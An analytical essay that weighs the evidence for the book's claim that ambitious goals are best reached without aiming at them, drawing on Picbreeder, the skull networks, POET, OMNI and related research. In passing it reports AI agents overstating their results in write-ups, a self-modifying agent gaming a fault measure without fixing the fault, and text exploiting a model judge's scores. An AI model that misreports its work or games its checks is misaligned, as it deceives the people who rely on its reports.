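| Random choices | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI agents | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI agents with 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

Without a goal, the basic agents kept returning to the same few images, so their archives were hardly more varied than those produced by random choices. Giving ten agents different personalities didn't help much. One that preferred terracotta colours filled its part of the archive with nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, variety approached or matched the human level, but 10% to 20% of the images were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret.

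So leaving out the goal is not enough to produce Picbreeder's results. Sakana AI suggests that people are better at recognising a lucky accident, developing it and then making a larger leap, and that nobody yet fully understands how they do it. The book's advice to follow what is interesting relies heavily on this ability.

The new experiment also provides a small counterexample to the claim that steps rarely resemble the result. People and AI agents each bred a car without setting out to. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the agents' line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. A search that rewarded resemblance to cars could plausibly have followed much of the agents' route. Earle and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it can't show which kind of route is more common.

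### A better matching score

The score may also have been a poor guide. A pixel that is off by half the possible range counts as 92% wrong, and one off by the whole range counts as 99% wrong, so the score barely improves when a badly wrong pixel first gets closer to its target. Comparing pixel by pixel also ignores much of what people see. A picture of black and white stripes looks the same when shifted sideways by the width of one stripe, but almost every pixel is then wrong.

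Woolley and Stanley tested their score on the simple pattern by giving the search the correct wiring and letting it change only the five weights. The search succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. This shows that the score can guide small adjustments on an easy image, but not that it works well for a skull.

Their main reply is that no measure of similarity would help, because the early steps don't resemble the target. Stanley goes further in lecture slides: "A better image-matcher would be worse". A later paper by Dean and Cheney, *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, contradicts this prediction. They used NEAT to try to reproduce five images, four of them from Picbreeder. With an ordinary pixel score, the search got stuck on simple, blurry pictures. They then changed only the score, using one based on a trained vision network, which matches human judgments of similarity more closely. The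 resulting pictures usually had the right general shape, and their similarity to the targets averaged 0.44 out of 1 on the new score.

Similarity rose to 0.62 when Dean and Cheney also used gradient descent to adjust each new network's weights, and to 0.71 when they gave the networks extra inputs for fine detail. The version without gradients reached only 0.50 even when it ran for 6,500 generations instead of 200, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. None of these searches reproduced the images exactly, and the dolphin remained difficult. But the target was the same in every version, so much of the difficulty came from the score and the way the search made new candidates.

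Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the problem of matching user-bred images. They found that quality diversity algorithms, which look for varied solutions as well as good ones, did far better than a search that only followed the objective. This supports the book's claim that rewarding resemblance alone discards useful steps, but it also shows that a search can keep those steps while still using a target.

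### Two skulls that look the same

A search that aimed for the skull has reproduced it. Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, converted the evolved skull network into an equivalent network with regular layers. They randomized its weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The copy looked identical to the original. This refutes Woolley's conclusion that such images "are only found effectively when they are not the objective", at least for a search that can use gradients. But success depended on the wiring, since gradient descent failed on the original, irregular network.

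Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the two networks worked. Since the only inputs are pixel positions, the output of each hidden unit is also a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and remains through the final one, with separate units for the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer.

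Changing a single weight shows the difference between the two networks. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the mouth or makes one eye wink while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because the network represents a single fact, such as the shape of an eye socket, several times over, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

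Two candidates can therefore have the same score and behave identically, yet differ greatly in what a small change to them can produce. If someone wanted a skull with a wider mouth, the evolved network would be a much better starting point. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the order in which features were discovered. In the evolved line, symmetry came long before anything like a face, and a face came before the skull, so each new feature could build on the last. Gradient descent instead adjusted the whole picture towards the skull from the start.

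They present this as a hypothesis about a toy problem, and say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid it. They suspect that large language models have a similar fault. GPT-3, for example, could add pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, which could mean that its internal organisation improved or that it learned to cover more cases separately.

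It is also unclear how much of the difference between the skulls comes from having a target. The two networks differ in the training method, in whether a person judged the results, and in whether the network started small and grew. The in-depth analysis covered three images, all from Picbreeder, where people chose which images to keep breeding and may well have favoured networks that varied in pleasing ways. Picbreeder networks aren't always tidily organised either. Dean and Cheney cite an earlier study in which the dolphin scored low on three measures of tidy organisation.

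The obvious control would be a skull that NEAT had reached by aiming at it, but no run produced one. Kumar and colleagues rely instead on Woolley and Stanley's finding that networks aimed at simple targets were several times larger than the originals. But longer runs could explain the extra connections in the crescent copies just as well as the target does. The original crescent took 12 generations and the copies took thousands, which gave NEAT far more time to add connections. The final networks were also about the same size whatever the target. The ten skull runs shown in the paper ended with 22 to 29 connections, while the original skull had 57.

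Sakana AI also reports that a skull the AI agents bred without a target responds more smoothly to changes than the one from gradient descent, though less cleanly than the one humans bred. That fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation, but the agents' network also started small and grew, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the target from the effect of NEAT.

### Conjectures as targets

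Mathematics is a different kind of test, because mathematicians often name their targets decades before anyone reaches them. The local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, dates from 1991. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October 2026, and a version that a computer can check followed the next day, according to OpenAI's post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around.

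The conjecture was an ambitious target by any ordinary standard, and someone had stated it 35 years earlier. A defender of the book could reply that the necessary steps must have been in place by 2026, so the conjecture was no longer ambitious in the relevant sense. But if reaching a goal always proves it wasn't ambitious, no success could count against the thesis.

A conjecture may allow more routes to success than the skull did, because any valid proof settles it, while Woolley and Stanley's search had to reproduce one particular picture. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a finished argument, but it doesn't rate how close a failed attempt came. The proof therefore shows that a system can reach an ambitious goal named in advance. It doesn't show that the system got there by moving steadily closer, since a finished proof doesn't record the attempts that came before it.

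The history of the same conjecture also supports the idea of unforeseen stepping stones. In 2000 Thomas Wolff introduced a technique now called decoupling to make progress on local smoothing. Fifteen years later, Jean Bourgain, Ciprian Demeter and Larry Guth used decoupling to solve a problem from the 1930s about counting whole-number solutions to systems of equations. Few number theorists would have looked for the missing step in the study of waves. Yet Wolff found it while aiming at progress on local smoothing, so a stepping stone to one result can be a by-product of pursuing another.

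Matrix multiplication has a clearer measure of progress, an exponent that describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. With the schoolbook method, the exponent is 3, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen's 1969 method lowered it to about 2.81, and decades of further work brought it to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, for which doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8. OpenAI added a proof in November that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported that month.

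People had pursued a lower exponent for more than half a century, so this is another success for aiming. But how one states the aim matters, because anyone who insisted on reaching 2 was looking for a method that doesn't exist. Asking what the exponent is allowed for an answer that many experts did not expect, and settling the question took both a faster method and a proof that no method has a lower exponent.

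Like the skull, these successes are weak evidence because people notice the attempts that succeed. Estimating how often aiming works would require counting the conjectures that people and AI systems have tried and failed to settle.

### A clear measure and little progress

AI agents recently failed at a task where both the target and the measure were clear. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new way to train models. The standard was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper that introduced this method, but they could run experiments and measure how much each idea helped.

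GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

This shows that a precise score is not enough to produce an innovation, which fits the book's argument. But every agent had the score, so the test can't show that the score misdirected their search. They may have had too few good ideas or carried them out badly. The newer models' results point partly to poor execution, because those models knew the idea and still fell short. Similarly, naming the expert's strategy often didn't help in the searches for fast GPU kernels. The test also covers only one innovation, and the people who devised that innovation were presumably trying to improve training too.

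### A strong thesis and a weaker one

The book's argument contains two claims that are easier to assess separately. The stronger claim is that aiming at an ambitious result makes people less likely to reach it. The weaker one is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which steps will lead there, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal will discard some necessary steps.

The evidence favours the weaker thesis. The eye's ancestry, the history of decoupling and the maze experiments all illustrate it. In the mazes, robots had to move away from the exit to reach it. Gaier and colleagues' result shows that protecting different kinds of candidate helps even when the target stays the same. The strong thesis has much less support. Woolley and Stanley's experiment comes closest to testing it, but gradient descent later reached the skull when given it as a target. OpenAI's models also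 proved a conjecture that mathematicians had pursued for decades.

Part of the strong thesis holds for people who don't need a particular result. A community that would be equally happy with a skull, a car or a butterfly loses little by following whatever looks promising. A hospital that needs a treatment for one disease can't accept some other result, but it can apply the weaker thesis by funding some research whose connection with the disease isn't yet clear.

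How much support such research deserves depends on how badly resemblance predicts usefulness, which someone could measure from Picbreeder's records. For each published ancestor of the skull, one could count how many images in the archive at the time looked more like a skull. If the ancestors usually ranked near the top, a search that kept the few hundred images most like a skull would have preserved them. If they ranked no higher than the average image, the search would have needed another criterion to keep them.

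## Problems whose good outcomes cannot be specified in advance

Measuring how much an image looks like a skull requires a skull to compare it with, and Picbreeder's users had no such target when they started. A better optimiser would not have helped them, because an optimiser increases a given score, and nobody had a score for whether a picture was worth finding.

There are three situations to distinguish. In the first, people know the goal but not how to reach it. For example, an engineer who wants a two-legged robot to cross a course with wide gaps can write a program that recognises a crossing, even if the robot's early scores are deceptive. Better search can help a great deal here, as novelty search did in the mazes.

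In other cases, people can recognise success but not describe it. An editor knows a good short story after reading it, but can't write a formula to rank a million drafts. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, compare this ability to Justice Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it". A search can still run if someone looks at every candidate, but the editor can't tell from liking a finished story which clumsy draft could lead to another good story.

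The standard of success can also change with what the search finds. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhanced POET* that evolution creates problems as well as solutions. Reaching leaves high in a tree is a problem, and giraffes and caterpillars are two solutions. Before there were trees, a long neck gave an animal no access to leaves, so even a perfectly accurate ranking of animals at that time would not have favoured a giraffe on that basis, and any score fixed then would have become outdated once trees appeared.

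### What makes a system open-ended

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or research papers. An observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict artifact T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The sequence is novel if less predictable artifacts always lie ahead:

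for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

One might expect random noise to be novel but not learnable. Under this definition, it's closer to the reverse. Suppose a screen shows a black or white dot at random each second, and the observer at first expects white 90% of the time. The expected loss is then 1.74 bits per dot. It falls to 1.03 bits when the observer's estimate reaches 60%, and to 1 bit at 50%, so the observer does learn something. But at any given moment, the thousandth dot ahead is exactly as hard to predict as the next one, so the noise isn't novel. Dots that simply alternate fail the same condition, because an observer who has spotted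 the pattern predicts every later dot perfectly. (Read strictly, both also fail learnability once there is nothing left to learn, since the loss has to keep falling.)

A system fails learnability more clearly if its surprises are unrelated to its past. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Each channel may be a surprise, but watching the earlier ones doesn't help predict the next.

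A dull system can meet both conditions. Suppose a machine publishes a list of coin flips every day, each adding one new flip to the previous list. An observer who has seen t lists knows the first t flips, so predicting list T has a loss of T − t bits. That loss grows with T and shrinks with t, as the definition requires. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting, through a loss function that determines which features are worth predicting. An observer with no interest in coin flips would choose a loss that ignores them. This works, but the definition then takes a judgement of what is interesting as given.

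Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer knows and can learn. A mouse can't learn the principles behind a series of aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them, while an engineering student would find them novel and learnable. It also depends on the time span considered. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world, stops producing much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that month. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition but places current AI systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

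### Rival definitions

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability don't show whether an agent is getting better at anything. They ask instead how much an agent has to know to earn a given reward. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's action, the "bit-equivalent" of an average reward ρ is

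B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ,

where I is the information that the action carries about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T.

Most standard test problems do not meet this condition. With 1,000 slot machines, naming the best one takes at most about 10 bits, so an agent soon has nothing useful left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy construct a problem that does meet it. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each of which changes the reward by an unknown amount, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, and finding more of them always takes more information and raises the reward.

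This definition rules out the growing list of coin flips, since knowing the flips earns no reward. But it requires a reward function that stays the same forever, so it describes endless improvement by a known standard. It doesn't cover the giraffe's case, in which the standard changes.

Olivier Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness differently, requiring only that something new to the observer always comes later. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires that novelty keep exceeding what any fixed, finite description could generate. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley listed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution: individuals must meet some minimal criterion to reproduce, their evolution must create new ways to meet it, they must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become.

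### Good enough instead of best

A search can also replace its objective with a minimal criterion, keeping every candidate that passes a test without ranking them. Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied this in 2017 to mazes and the neural networks that solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a single run of this system kept producing new and more complex mazes without a behaviour descriptor or an archive.

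The method's lack of ranking causes two weaknesses, which together mean that complexity can grow only by drift. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing rewards solving it better. And if a new maze is slightly too hard for every current network, the search deletes it, even if a network could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

The criterion can also be a poor measure of what the designer wants. If the aim is an endless supply of interesting mazes, requiring that at least one network solve each maze is a very low standard, because a straight corridor meets it, and so do a thousand slightly different corridors.

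### Problems that evolve with their solvers

POET keeps the idea of a minimal criterion but adds practice. It maintains a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The first course is flat. POET then repeats three steps:

1. Make altered copies of courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200, and keep copies that are neither too hard nor too easy, meaning that a walker scores between 50 and 300 on them. Prefer the most novel.
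2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Test walkers on other courses, and replace a course's walker if a visitor does better.

When the population is full, new courses replace the oldest ones. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* tested whether this indirect route was necessary by training new walkers directly on three hard courses that the algorithm had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so they learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle. A planned curriculum, which increased the difficulty step by step from flat ground to the target course, often worked on the easier courses but fell short on the harder ones.

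These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The test courses were ones POET had already solved, much as the skull became a target only after Picbreeder's users had found it. The curriculum also received the same amount of computation as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, excluding all the other branches. The experiment shows that direct training can fail on courses that an indirect route has solved. A test on independently chosen courses would show how often POET reaches a particular goal.

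POET also ran out of new problems. Each course was described by a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps, so only a few kinds of obstacle were possible. Wang and colleagues replaced these numbers with the kind of network that draws Picbreeder's images, which can produce a landscape of any shape. They judged whether a landscape posed a new challenge by how the walkers ranked on it. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. If three walkers have the ranks (0.5, 0, −0.5) on one course and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on another, the distance between the courses is √2. If the order stays the same, the distance is zero, however different the courses look.

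Since there is no expected result to measure progress against, Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that some walker eventually solved, excluding any that were too hard or too easy for all the walkers up to then. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They expect that even this version would eventually exhaust the challenges an obstacle course can offer.

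Wang and colleagues consider the objection that this is an aimless walk through the space of problems. They reply that the walkers learned useful skills, such as crossing very uneven ground and bracing for a landing after a long fall. That is a fair answer, but POET changes only the obstacles, and every course still rewards moving forward efficiently without falling. Its success is therefore evidence about problems with a known goal and an unknown path, but offers little evidence about problems where nobody knows what would be worth achieving.

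Its criteria can also fail. A walker can score more than 50 points on a course with a long flat stretch before an impassable gap, so the course may enter the population even though nothing will ever solve it. Because the ranking doesn't account for the margins between scores, two walkers of nearly equal ability might swap places by luck and make an ordinary course count as a new kind of challenge.

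### Goals that an agent sets itself

An agent can also invent its own goals and practise reaching them, which researchers call autotelic learning. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, built such an agent, CARL, for a simulated world named Lenia. Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. A cell's value grows when the weighted sum of its neighbourhood is close to a set level, and shrinks otherwise. Some patterns, called solitons, hold together under this rule and glide across the grid. They are delicate, and the same kind of random disturbance may make one turn, dissolve, spread over the whole grid or change into a different stable pattern.

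CARL samples a goal at the start of each episode. At every step it observes the grid and raises or lowers the values of a few cells, and it receives a reward for meeting the goal. Across a wide range of Lenia's rules, it found stable solitons more often than simpler search methods did. It also learned to steer existing solitons with few interventions, and people could then guide a soliton through a maze by giving only directions.

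The agent chooses its goals, but its designers decide what can be a goal and how to measure success. If the possible goals are stable patterns and directions of travel, a pattern that splits in two and then recombines does not count as a success, even if a biologist might find it remarkable. An agent that practices many goals may also end up mastering those that are easiest to score. Self-chosen goals therefore work better for finding many skills of a known type than for finding an unknown type of skill.

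### People as judges

The main advantage of human choice is that a person can notice a result that no designer anticipated. But it takes a lot of human effort. A Picbreeder user who breeds 15 images at a time for 20 generations looks at 300 images. Judging the 4.5 million images in one of Woolley and Stanley's automated runs would take 15,000 such sessions.

People can save effort by choosing only now and then and leaving the rest to an automatic search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) tested this approach with six users in Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, comparing it with novelty search alone and with objective-driven search. It also anticipates the objection that the users could see the way through the maze. Users who can see the exit add knowledge of the path, so their success would not show that human taste can guide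 a search when nobody knows where it should go.

Human choice becomes a misspecified objective when what people pick differs from what they want. For example, if a site is meant to find images that lead to many others, but users click on whatever looks striking, the search will produce striking images, some of which may have little potential for further change.

### Language models as judges of interest

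A language model can make far more judgements than a person can, and it has learned from a vast amount of writing about what people find interesting or boring. Zhang and colleagues used these judgements to choose training tasks. They started with learning progress, a rule that favours tasks on which an agent's success rate is changing. The rule filters out tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but not pointless ones. For example, an agent could keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways indefinitely and make measurable progress each time.

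OMNI therefore uses a language model to classify tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If all tasks have equal learning progress, 90 boring tasks together have less than a tenth of the weight of one interesting task.

The main test, a simplified game called Crafter, had 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. The second test, BabyAI, had 1,364 tasks, each made up of one to five instructions, such as going to an object, picking one up or opening a door. The table shows the median number of tasks, over ten runs, that the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

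| Rule for choosing tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and a language model (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring Crafter tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it rarely practised them. But the researchers had decided beforehand which Crafter tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were mostly repetitions. The test shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition and that filtering it out speeds up learning, but not that the model could pick out an important new idea.

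In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, a language model proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checks them. One task was to slice a potato with a knife. The code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, and then that the potato is sliced. It never checks that the agent used the knife, so even a sensible goal can become a slightly wrong objective when it is written as code.

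*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a later system in which a model decides whether each new task is interesting by comparing it with the most similar tasks in an archive. The standard can change as the archive grows, so a task that was worth adding early on may be repetitive a hundred tasks later.

### When writers and judges are both models

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applies a similar idea to creative writing. It uses MAP-Elites with a language model that writes each new text, rates its quality and assigns it to a cell. For stories about a spy and a politician, the cells ranged from romance to horror and from happy endings to tragic ones. The quality score came from the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the text was a good story on the topic.

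When the model rated the texts itself, the method clearly beat every alternative, including a search for quality alone. The difference was much smaller when the researchers and some colleagues rated the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. By their ratings, the method scored 0.772 for quality and variety combined, compared with 0.767 for reusing one fixed prompt with a few examples. They rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher on average, at 4.13 against 3.90. The search for quality alone scored lower on both measures, at 0.650 and 3.53, so protecting variety seems to have helped.

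The model's quality scores mostly matched readers' judgments, but less closely for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. The scores were therefore least reliable for the texts that such a search keeps. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrases that raise the model's scores without impressing people.

People also still had to name the kinds of variety they wanted. When the cells recorded whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which a writer would have cared about but no cell recorded.

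*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with people as judges of mathematics problems. In the study, 63 people rated problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings of interest accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages. The averages from one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

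The models were less like people in other respects. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest, but 90% or more for reasoning models. A search that used such a model to find interesting problems might collect hard ones instead, including tedious calculations. Most models also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. Pools of several models came much closer, which is consistent with the rebuilt Picbreeder, where variety approached the human level only with 1,000 personalities. The study used only 18 problems, two of them controls, so the exact percentages could change with a larger set.

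### Whether every search has an objective

One can object that none of these methods gets rid of objectives. Every search keeps some candidates and drops others, and the criterion it uses could be called its objective. Wiegand made this argument about novelty search, and it applies equally to POET's range of scores or a language model's judgment.

The objection is correct, but criteria still differ in the knowledge they require. Scoring candidates by their resemblance to a result requires knowing the result. A minimal criterion only requires knowing what counts as failure. Novelty requires knowing which differences matter, and a judge has to recognise promise in something unfamiliar. When nobody can describe a good outcome, a designer may still be able to meet one of the other requirements.

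Criteria also differ in how strongly they favour candidates the judge has overrated. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve. Among 1,000 candidates, the top scorer's error is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.6 for candidates in the upper half. True quality is above the mean by the same amounts, so choosing the top scorer still gives a better candidate on average.

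That reasoning applies to a single choice, but a search that builds on its winners for thousands of rounds can accumulate whatever raises the score most easily, and exploiting errors in the score is often easier than improving quality. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports a run in which a self-modifying agent scored highly on a measure of a fault without fixing the fault. A pass mark limits the pressure to exploit such errors, because a candidate gains nothing by exceeding it, but it also gives up the quality that ranking would have found.

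A designer can check for such errors with a judge that took no part in the selection. Because the search had never used the human readers' opinions, those readers could show how little the model's highest ratings of its stories meant. If the search had selected stories by those opinions, checking the result would have required different readers.
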